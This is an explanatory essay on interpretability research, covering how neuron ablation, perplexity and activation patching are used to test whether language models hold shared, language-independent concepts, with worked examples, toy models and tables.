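# Evidence for abstract concepts inside language models, and what interpretability methods can show

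## Neurons, ablation and the meanings of "abstract"

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict text piece by piece. Most such models handle many languages. If asked for the opposite of "small", of French "petit" or of Chinese "小", a model will answer correctly in the language of the question. It might hold separate associations for each language, so that the French answer does not depend on anything used for the English one. Or it might use one shared internal representation for all three answers and add the language at the end. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, have looked for a shared representation, and several think they have found it. If they are right, there is still the question of whether it is a concept in the sense in which a person has the concept of smallness.

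In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, these three questions. They used a trained tool to break the model's activity into features, patterns that each respond to one kind of content, and picked out 27 that seemed to be multilingual. Twenty of the 27 were active on all three questions, but only ten influenced the answer enough to stay in the simplified diagrams for all three. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls this sharing "a degree of conceptual universality" in a summary for general readers. The best candidate for the one thing is therefore a group of features that overlaps a good deal from language to language but isn't identical. Whether "conceptual" is the right word depends on what the researchers measured.

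### From text to neurons

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and gives each token a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, studied a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, that has 64 of them. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other tokens in the text, and then a feed-forward block works on each token's vector by itself. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a change and adds it on. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it for layer i as

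rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the stream, a is the output of the attention block and m is the output of the feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the end of the text into a score for every possible next token.

The plus signs matter. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that the blocks have added so far. A researcher can therefore treat each contribution as a separate term and ask what would happen without it. (The subtraction is not quite clean. Later blocks compute their own terms from the stream, so taking out one term changes others further along.)

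The feed-forward block consists of neurons. In the textbook version, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is called the neuron's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67.

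Most current models have a more elaborate neuron, of a type that Shazeer (2020) proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use it, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the steps. The neuron has two sets of incoming weights, so it computes two totals from the same vector, a gate total and an input total. It puts the gate total through the Swish function, which leaves large positive numbers almost as they are and shrinks strongly negative ones almost to nothing. Then it multiplies:

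activation = Swish(gate total) × input total

A third set of weights makes up the neuron's output vector, which is fixed after training. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

If the gate total is 3 and the input total is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds its output vector at that strength. If the input total is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same vector. If the gate total is −4 and the input total is 2, the activation is about −0.1, and the neuron contributes almost nothing. A strongly negative activation can therefore have as large an effect as a strongly positive one, which the textbook picture does not predict.

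A neuron responds to certain directions in the residual stream and pushes the stream in a direction of its own. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". They add that their method does not need the assumption that such directions stand for concepts, which only helps intuition. The neuron's arithmetic is certain, but the labels "Ireland" and "Dublin" are an interpretation of it.

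Qwen3.8-27B has 17,408 of these neurons in each layer, about 1.1 million in all. Nordfors uses "neuron" to mean one unit of the feed-forward block, but *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts any single row or column of the model's parameter matrices as a neuron. A gated unit has three such sets of weights, so the two works' counts and percentages cannot be compared directly.

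### Switching neurons off

A neuron may be active whenever a text is about snow without affecting how the network handles snow. Researchers test for an effect by ablation, which means switching the neuron off and seeing what changes. Feucht and Bau describe an early case in a network that sorts photographs by scene. One unit responded to snow, and when researchers set it to zero, the network's accuracy on ski resorts fell by 9 to 10 per cent. In language models, researchers often switch off thousands of neurons together. They may set each one to zero or hold it at its average value, and the choice can affect the result.

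With photographs there is an obvious thing to measure, namely whether the network names the right scene. A language model does so many things that researchers often fall back on a general measure of how badly it predicts text, perplexity. They take a real text, note the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next, take the geometric mean of those probabilities and divide 1 by it. For a text of two tokens, before and after an ablation, the sum might go like this:

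- Intact model: probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, geometric mean 1/4, perplexity 4.
- Neurons off: probabilities 1/10 and 1/40, geometric mean 1/20, perplexity 20.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens; perfect prediction would give 1. Chen and colleagues judge how important a group of neurons is by how much perplexity in a given language rises without it. This is a sensible way to measure the amount of damage, but we can learn little from it about the kind of damage, because a model will predict the next token badly whether it can no longer follow a sentence or can no longer produce French verb endings.

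### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons in language models typically respond to more than one topic, which makes the models much harder to interpret. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *DUNE* (2026) reports on three of them in a layer of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. One responds to both code for styling web pages and conversational prose, another to passages on chemistry, biology and software, and the third to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

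One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own mixture of neurons and letting the mixtures overlap. For example, two neurons can keep two ideas completely separate, or they can represent three ideas as different blends of the two neurons, with some interference when several ideas come up at once. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to represent each thing separately. Researchers dispute how far this counts against studying individual neurons, now that Arora and colleagues have traced a model's choice between singular and plural verbs to about 200 of them.

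A polysemantic neuron may be active on both the English and the Chinese prompt about "small", but for a different reason in each. Overlap in activity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and researchers still need to test whether the neuron has the same function in both.

### Three claims under one word

Researchers use "abstract" to make different claims, which are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues study neurons that matter for processing all six languages they tested, and conclude that these neurons support "the emergence of abstract thought". Nordfors uses "abstract" for patterns of relations that aren't specific to any subject, such as the tipping point. Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude's internal computations as "highly abstract" because they carry over between very different contexts.

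The most modest meaning of "abstract" is that the same part of the model has the same function whatever language the text is in. If a group of neurons represents smallness in this way, removing it should make the model worse at handling all three of "small", "petit" and "小".

One can also claim that the same part of a model has the same function across subject areas. A lake ecosystem can absorb stress for years and then collapse, and a legislature can keep working as its parties drift apart until, past some point, it locks up. If a model uses the same neurons to recognise the tipping point in both, those neurons are abstract with respect to topic. Neither this claim nor the one about languages implies the other. A part might link "small", "petit" and "小" but have no function outside questions of size, and another might detect tipping points in every science, but only in English. Both are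 claims that one part has the same function across many surface forms, which can be called functional abstraction.

Many psychologists and philosophers think having a concept takes more than a steady response to a word and its translations, though they differ on exactly what it takes. Someone who has the concept of a debt, for example, can apply it to new cases, combine it with other ideas and draw inferences from it. Cognitive abstraction means that the model as a whole can do these things, whereas functional abstraction concerns only a part of the model.

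The vocabulary of interpretability makes it easier to go from finding a shared feature to claiming that the model can reason with a concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" identifiable in different contexts. If the 20 shared features in Claude do what their labels suggest, they are concepts by this definition without any further experiment. The definition works well for labeling the contents of a network, and it deliberately allows for units that no human language has a word for, but it does not require that the model be able to reason with them.

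The concept of debt shows how one claim about abstraction can be true of a model while others are false. A rather poor model might have one group of neurons that is active on "debt", on French "dette" and on Chinese "债务". In each language, these neurons would make words that often appear near "debt", such as loan, interest, bank and repay, more probable. Switching them off would raise perplexity on texts about debt in all three languages. Because the same neurons have the same effect in each language, this model would have functional abstraction across languages.

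Suppose the model is then asked three questions. In the first, Ana owes Ben ten euros and Ben owes Carla ten euros, and the model has to say how a single payment could settle everything (Ana pays Carla). In the second, Ben has forgiven the debt, and the model has to say what Ana still owes. The third describes an island where neighbours lend each other days of work, without using the word "debt", and asks who is behind. The model gets all three wrong, because knowing which words turn up near "debt" is not enough to work out who owes what to whom. It has something like an entry in a multilingual dictionary, but it lacks the concept of debt.

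Large models today handle questions like these without trouble, so the poor model does not describe them. But perplexity would rise after the ablation both in the poor model and in a model that reasons correctly about debts, so an observer cannot tell from the rise alone which kind of model is under study. An absence of shared neurons would not show that a model reasons poorly, either, because a model with entirely separate neurons for French and Chinese could still reason well about debts in both.

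Evidence from several subject areas comes somewhat closer to showing that a model has a concept. Suppose the debt neurons also played the same role for favours owed between friends and for the "technical debt" that programmers build up when they put off repairs to their code. This would be some evidence of a concept, because having one partly involves applying it to unfamiliar kinds of cases. But it wouldn't show whether the model has learned that a forgiven debt no longer has to be repaid.

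### Which experiments bear on which claim

Researchers have used several designs, and they do not all test the same thing.

| What researchers do | What the result bears on |
|---|---|
| Switch off neurons that matter in every language tested, and compare the damage with that from other neurons | Whether the same part works across languages |
| Switch off the neurons for a pattern such as the tipping point, or those for a topic, and see which of the two the model can still name | Whether the same part works across subject areas |
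| Copy an internal state from a prompt in one language into a run in another (activation patching) | Whether a state carries the same content across languages |
| Trace features from question to answer, and exchange some of them for others | Whether the same steps serve several languages, and sometimes several subjects |
| Compare snapshots of a model from different stages of its training | When shared parts appear, and whether better performance comes with them |
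| Train a probe, a tool that tries to read a property such as the language of a text from internal states | Whether the shared states are really free of language |
| Give the model new cases, new combinations and inferences to draw | Whether the model has a concept in the cognitive sense |

Only the design in the bottom row tests cognitive abstraction directly. The others examine parts of a model, so using their results as evidence of a concept requires a further argument that connects what a part does with what the model can infer.

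## What can be inferred from switching neurons off

An ablation study runs a model twice on the same text, once intact and once with a part switched off. If the output differs, the ablation caused the difference. Neurologists rarely get evidence this clean, because they can't choose what a stroke damages, or undo the damage and test the patient again. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know a language model's whole causal structure down to single parameters, although the parameters have no obvious meaning. An ablation can therefore show that a part affected the output, but it is much harder to establish what the part was doing.

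### What to write in a neuron's place

A neuron always has some activation, so a researcher who wants it off has to write in another number. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives a useful way to think about the options, which is to split a part's output into two terms:

activation on this text = average over many texts + deviation on this text

Take a neuron that averages 5 and has an activation of 7 on some French sentence.

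- Zero ablation writes in 0. This removes both terms, and it answers the question of how well the model does with no output from the neuron at all.
- Mean ablation writes in 5. The average stays and only the deviation goes, so the question is what the model loses when the neuron no longer distinguishes this text from others.
- Resample ablation writes in the neuron's activation on another text, say 4. Now the question is what the model does when the neuron responds as if to that other text. Researchers often pick a text with a different right answer. (This is the same operation as activation patching.)

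The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts. For example, a neuron's average over French texts still includes whatever it contributes to French in general, while its average over an equal mix of French and Chinese texts no longer separates the two languages.

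*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero, the obvious value for a neuron that is "off", to be neutral for the model. The neuron in the example may never come near 0 on real text. Worse, setting a neuron to zero can distort the other numbers that later blocks receive. Before a block reads the residual stream, the model normalizes it by dividing every number in the vector by a measure of the vector's overall size, usually the root mean square. Suppose the vector is (100, 1, 2, 2) and one neuron supplies the 100. The root mean square is about 50, so the block receives (2, 0.02, 0.04, 0.04). With the neuron at zero, the vector is (0, 1, 2, 2), its root mean square is 1.5, and the block receives (0, 0.67, 1.33, 1.33). Removing one number has made the other three about 33 times larger. The later blocks were not trained on such inputs, so they may produce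 nonsense for reasons unrelated to the information the neuron carried.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured a milder version of this in a small model. They ablated one attention head (one of several working in parallel in an attention block) and looked at the tokens where that head contributed most to the right answer. The residual stream shrank on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 98.75 per cent after mean ablation and on 90.66 per cent after resample ablation. In the image networks studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), however, setting units to their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero.

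Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They gave models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. If a neuron has activation a on one statement and b on its partner, then writing in the value v gives a dose of

λ = (v − m) / ((a − b) / 2), where m is the midpoint of a and b.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 puts in the partner's value. If the neuron's value is a = 6 on the true statement and b = 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of (0 − 4) / 2 = −2. This is meant to remove the signal, but it pushes the neuron twice as far towards "false" as the false statement itself would. For a neuron with other values, setting it to zero could be a mild dose. Two neurons that are both set to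 zero may therefore receive quite different doses, so a ranking of neurons by the damage this causes mixes their importance with the size of the dose.

### An example with three units

A part can be indispensable without representing what the model loses when it goes. A toy model makes this easy to see. It completes "The opposite of small is", or the French equivalent, and knows only four words: "big", "small", "grand" and "petit". It has three units. The concept unit is +1 if the answer should mean big and −1 if it should mean small. The language unit is +1 for English and −1 for French. The scaling unit is 3 on every prompt. Each word gets a score:

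score = scaling unit × (concept unit × meaning + language unit × language)

Here "meaning" is +1 for the two words that mean big and −1 for the two that mean small, and "language" is +1 for the English words and −1 for the French ones. On the English prompt, "big" scores 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, "small" and "grand" score 0, and "petit" scores −6. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "big" a probability of 99.5 per cent. The perplexity is 1 divided by this probability, or about 1.0.

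In the table, the borrowed value comes from the English prompt with the opposite answer, and the averages include equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt.

| Unit changed | Perplexity, set to zero | Right meaning, set to zero | Right language, set to zero | Perplexity, set to average | Perplexity, borrowed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Concept | 2.0 | 50% | 99.8% | 2.0 | 405 |
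| Language | 2.0 | 99.8% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Scaling | 4.0 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The French prompt gives the same figures, so a researcher who zeroes one unit at a time and looks for units that matter in both languages will rank the scaling unit first. But that unit has the same value on every prompt, so it carries no information about any of them and can't encode a concept of size. Setting it to its average instead of zero makes this clear, because it already has that value and the change has no effect.

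The language unit is also on the list, since the model needs it in both English and French. A unit can therefore matter in every language even if it carries only information about language. Without the concept unit, the model gives "big" and "small" equal probability, and without the language unit, it does the same for "big" and "grand". Perplexity is 2.0 in both cases, so only the kind of error distinguishes the two units.

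Some neurons in real models come close to the scaling unit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that rescale the residual stream through the last normalization step and favour no particular set of tokens. They change how evenly the model spreads its probabilities but barely change the order of the candidates. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating the top three neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Medium, an older model, changed the spread of the probabilities far more, in relative terms, than it changed the prediction error. Perplexity can therefore rise after an ablation just because the model has become less sure of the same answer.

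### Parts that everything depends on

A few parts of large models matter far more than these. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would disable a model. They added noise to an input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in order from the most changed until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons in 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. With seven neurons zeroed, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about the capital of France with a row of backslashes and scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested.

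(They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, for single values computed by any of the three sets of weights in a feed-forward block and by some other components. Most of the critical ones belong to the set that writes the block's output.)

Qin and colleagues repeated the search in one of the models with English, French, German, Chinese and Spanish texts and found the same three neurons every time. A test that checked only whether a neuron matters in every language would rank these as the most shared neurons in the model. They would also be "needed" for the concepts of smallness and debt and for arithmetic, which is a good reason to doubt that they represent any of these things.

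Single weights can be critical as well. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed weights that earlier researchers had singled out, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five models. Size alone does not explain this, because zeroing the largest weights in five further models had no measurable effect. The apparent damage can depend heavily on the measure. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent (guessing would give about 25 per cent). Much of the model's knowledge had evidently survived, even though it could hardly predict text any more.

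Such parts may be regulating the size of other values or where attention goes. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied positions in the residual stream that hold enormous values on almost every token, whatever the text. After normalization, the model multiplies these positions by learned weights as small as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1, so they add very little to what the next block receives. But their large values cause normalization to shrink all the others, as the 100 did in the vector above. When Qiu and colleagues capped all values at 100 while training a standard model, training broke down. Other extreme values occur only on a few tokens. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalization turns them into nearly constant vectors, which allow the attention blocks to direct attention to tokens where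 it has little effect.

Qin and colleagues deny that their critical neurons are merely outliers of scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. But this only rules out rounding errors. Removing a neuron that sets the scale for all the others would do the same damage at any precision. At least some of these neurons seem more likely to have a scaling role, given where they are and how indiscriminate the damage is. A direct test would have to restore the scale after the ablation and check whether the model recovers.

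### When nothing breaks

A part of a model can matter even if ablating it does little harm, because later layers can compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues showed this in 2023 in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Certain late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and others call it self-repair.

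Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single attention heads, using a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, and the score falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute possibly 30 per cent of the repair to normalization alone. When removing a head shrinks the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, which raises the remaining scores.

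In one well-known case, self-repair hides nearly all of the damage. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much of that prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

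Gong and colleagues describe the eight as dormant backups that ablation can activate. Ahmad and colleagues disagree. In their experiments with true and false statements, one or two neurons in each model carried about half of the signal, and many later neurons opposed it even in the intact model. As the signal weakened, this opposition shrank in proportion, and beyond a certain point the later neurons began to support the signal. A backup's response would stay flat up to some threshold and then jump, but the measured responses lay close to straight lines, which also predicted the responses at strengths of the intervention that Ahmad and colleagues had held back. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 reliably responded in this way, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that the intervention could affect showed the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues had selected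 the 81 for their links to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, but the evidence favors opposition that is already present in the intact model over dormant backups.

Some of this opposition occurs even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. If the earlier contribution is removed, the next layer has less to undo.

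Switching neurons off one at a time can also miss important ones. Qin and colleagues identified four critical neurons in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The model's perplexity was 17.9 at the start and never rose above 25 when they zeroed any one, two or three of these neurons. When they zeroed all four, it rose to about 1.6 million.

Searching for shared neurons by switching neurons off will therefore miss any whose loss later layers can compensate for. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this compensation is more likely for more important parts of the model. Finding no shared neurons this way is weak evidence that the model has no shared representation.

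### Opposite deficits

Neuropsychologists faced the problem of general damage before language models existed. Suppose a patient can no longer read but still recognises faces. The injury may have hit a part of the brain that specialises in reading, or reading may be the harder task and the first to suffer from any injury. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described the double dissociation, a pattern that helps to decide between these explanations. If a second patient can read but no longer recognises faces, difficulty cannot explain both cases, because reading would have to be both harder and easier than recognising faces. The toy model shows a double dissociation between its concept unit and its language unit, and the scaling unit cannot produce one.

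In 1995 David Plaut showed that a double dissociation does not imply separate modules, each with its own function, as many neuropsychologists had inferred. He used a network that he and Tim Shallice had built to imitate a reading disorder in which people may read "river" as "ocean" (*Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice, 1993). Most people with the disorder do better with concrete words than with abstract ones, but a rare patient showed the reverse. The network turned a word's spelling into a pattern of meaning. "Clean-up" units then fed back into the meaning units and pulled a roughly correct pattern towards the nearest one the network had learned.

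No part of the network was reserved for concrete or abstract words, but cutting connections on the way from spelling to meaning hurt mainly abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units hurt mainly concrete ones. Concrete words had richer patterns of meaning in this network, so they gained more from the clean-up. Plaut also made many random cuts of the same kind in the same place, and some left the network worse at abstract words while others left it worse at concrete words. A later simulation, *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, produced the effect in a simpler network.

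The average difference between the two places was real, and it showed that concrete words relied more on the clean-up. But someone who had seen only the two sets of deficits might have wrongly inferred that the network had one store for concrete words and another for abstract ones. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociations cannot, as a general principle, reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that each case needs judging on its merits and alongside other evidence. This seems right, but double dissociations still have plenty of value because they rule out a difference in difficulty as the explanation.

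The largest recent example in language models is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026). They gave six models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they replaced the activations of the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons with those from a version of the problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same area and 2.5 per cent on tasks in other areas. Models whose language neurons were altered in this way made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. Altering the physical-reasoning neurons led models to draw wrong conclusions, though still in well-formed sentences.

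Chance differences between single lesions explain some of Plaut's results, but they cannot explain an average over 2,070 pairs of tasks. Han and colleagues also tested whether the neurons might just respond to the vocabulary of each area by running the analysis on GPT-2, which handles the words but fails the reasoning tasks. They found only a split between language and everything else. So the models use largely different neurons for different kinds of task. It is less certain that "social reasoning" correctly names what one group does, for the same reason that "concrete words" would have been a poor name for the clean-up units. Switching off the social-reasoning neurons also had the weakest effect of the four groups, reducing performance by 7.9 per cent on other social tasks and 2.0 per cent elsewhere.

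### Lesions in a microchip

Plaut's network was small and its workings were partly open to interpretation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, disabled them one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

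Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual logic of lesion studies, that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because losing it stops only that game. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as those that add binary digits, and a game depends on whichever circuits its program uses, so another game might or might not depend on the same transistor.

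This result challenges the practice of inferring a component's function from a lesion, because the lesions were exact and complete and the simulation had no noise. The problem was the choice of behaviour. A game uses thousands of operations at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article is much more like running a game than repeating an addition. This favours narrow tests, such as pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, over perplexity on general text.

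### Controls and what they rule out

Researchers who rely on ablation address these problems mostly through their choice of what to compare the damage with, but no comparison rules out every alternative explanation.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons, equal in number | Any loss of that many neurons would do the same | The chosen neurons may be critical to everything |
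| Neurons matched for activity, depth or size of disturbance | The damage comes from removing very active neurons, or from a large shock | Matched neurons may differ in some other general role |
| The neurons for another concept | The ablation harms the model in general | The neurons may serve typical words or formats of the concept |
| Several strengths of ablation | One task is more fragile than the other, or the effect exists only at an extreme value | The labels of the tasks may not fit the functions of the neurons |
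| Average or borrowed values in place of zero | The damage comes from an unnatural state | Contributions that are constant across the chosen texts go untested |

A comparison with random neurons is a weak test of whether neurons represent a concept. When Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 random neurons in models with 70 billion parameters or more, perplexity rose only gradually. Zeroing their critical neurons raised it by many orders of magnitude more, but this result is not evidence about any concept. Zeroing the critical neurons also had a larger effect than zeroing the 1,000 most active neurons, so high activity doesn't explain why they are critical. In the toy model, too, switching off the scaling unit would have a larger effect than switching off almost any random choice of units.

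Gong and colleagues used more closely matched controls to test whether their eight backup heads respond to the loss of three particular heads or to any disturbance of that size. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the original three in the damage they did, how far they shifted the output and their depth in the network. They then ranked all other heads by how much more each mattered after the removal. A score of 1 would mean that the eight backups ranked above all the others, and 0.5 is chance. Removing the original three heads gave a score of 0.94, and removing the matched sets gave about 0.40, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the heads that did the task.

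The best way to test whether some neurons carry a concept is to compare them with the neurons for another concept. If one set is for size and another for temperature, removing each set should harm its own concept and spare the other, in every language. Scaling units and critical neurons fail this test because removing them harms both concepts. Han and colleagues made this comparison between areas of ability, and experiments on patterns such as the tipping point make it between a pattern and its topic.

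Researchers can also vary the strength, or dose, of the ablation. A single ablation that hurts French more than English may only show that the model's French is more fragile, but several doses let researchers compare the two languages at equal levels of overall damage. They also reveal thresholds, like the sudden collapse at the fourth neuron in the small Llama model, and show when an intervention has left the range of natural activations. Ahmad and colleagues therefore limit their straight-line rule to doses between +1 and −1, beyond which the responses level off.

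None of these comparisons helps when the ablation has no effect. Researchers then have to ablate the parts they suspect of taking over as well, as Gong and colleagues did, or hold the later parts at the values they had in the intact model so that they cannot compensate.

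## Neurons shared between languages

Researchers first looked for neurons that serve a single language. In 2024, groups led by Tang and by Kojima each reported finding some. Kojima's group could control which language a model wrote in by changing a small number of neurons, according to the summary in Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*.

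Tang's group looked for neurons whose activity is uneven across languages. For each neuron, they worked out how often its activation is positive on text in each language. They divided each of these frequencies by their sum, which gives proportions p that add up to 1, and computed the entropy, a standard measure of evenness:

LAPE = −Σ p log p

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread across languages, and neurons with low values count as language-specific. A neuron that is active on 80 per cent of French sentences, 10 per cent of English ones and 10 per cent of Chinese ones has an entropy of 0.64. A neuron that is active equally often in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three languages. Mondal and colleagues point out that the result depends on which languages are compared, and that the method ignores negative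 activations, which can also carry information.

Similar languages had many of these neurons in common. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) reports that in the 2024 work, about a quarter of the neurons active on Japanese tasks were also active on Chinese ones, and switching off the neurons for one language harmed performance in the other. English had far fewer neurons of its own than the other languages, and Tang's group suggested that this is because English dominates the training data and serves as the default. However, *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites work on another model, BLOOM, in which similar languages did not always share many neurons.

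In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chen and colleagues looked instead for neurons that matter in every language. They propose that models develop a small set of neurons for thought that is not tied to any language. Their paper is partly a response to the idea that models "think in English", which is based on the finding that a model's internal states often resemble English even when the prompt is in another language. That idea is hard to reconcile with newer models doing some tasks better in other languages than in English.

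### How to find and score shared neurons

The procedure starts from a single comparison. Chen and colleagues take a text x and a neuron N, meaning any row or column of a parameter matrix, and ask how far the model's output vector moves when they set N to zero:

‖output(x) − output without N(x)‖ ≥ σ

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two vectors, and σ is a threshold. A neuron counts as related to French if it passes the threshold on the French sentences in the sample (on all of them, if the formula is taken literally). The shared neurons are those that pass in all six languages, and the exclusive neurons for French are all the others that pass in French. The name "exclusive" is a little misleading, because a neuron that matters in five of the six languages counts as exclusive to each of the five.

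Running a model once for every neuron would take far too long, so Chen and colleagues use a shortcut. They calculate how much the output of the neuron's own layer changes, and treat this as a stand-in for the effect on the whole model. For a unit in a feed-forward block, the calculation comes down to

impact = length of the list of its activations on the text × length of its output vector

If a neuron has activations of 2, −1 and 2 on a text of three tokens, its activation vector has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. If its output vector has length 0.5, its impact is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The shortcut therefore finds neurons that write a lot into the residual stream, whether or not later layers use what they write. A neuron that wrote the same large vector on every token would be selected in every language.

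Once they have the sets, Chen and colleagues compute three quantities:

- Shared-neuron ratio = number of shared neurons ÷ average number of exclusive neurons per language.
- Importance in a language = (rise in perplexity without the shared neurons ÷ number of shared neurons) ÷ (rise without that language's exclusive neurons ÷ number of those neurons).
- Language-agnostic score = log(1 + average importance over all languages).

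If a shared neuron matters exactly as much as an exclusive one, the importance is 1 and the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The table shows the calculation for a model with 3,000 shared neurons and two languages. All of its numbers are invented.

| | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the intact model | 10 | 12 |
| Perplexity without the 3,000 shared neurons | 610 | 912 |
| Perplexity without the exclusive neurons | 50 | 72 |
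| Number of exclusive neurons | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Rise per shared neuron | 600 / 3,000 = 0.2 | 900 / 3,000 = 0.3 |
| Rise per exclusive neuron | 40 / 2,000 = 0.02 | 60 / 4,000 = 0.015 |
| Importance | 10 | 20 |

The average importance is 15, so the score is log 16, or about 2.8. The shared-neuron ratio is 3,000 / 3,000 = 1. A model can therefore depend much more heavily on shared neurons than on exclusive ones, even if the shared neurons are no more numerous.

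### Twenty models, six languages

Chen and colleagues applied this to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sentences each in English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili from OSCAR, a large collection of web text. Few neurons passed the threshold, often less than 1 per cent of the total. The shared set and each language's exclusive set each contained roughly 0.3 per cent of all neurons.

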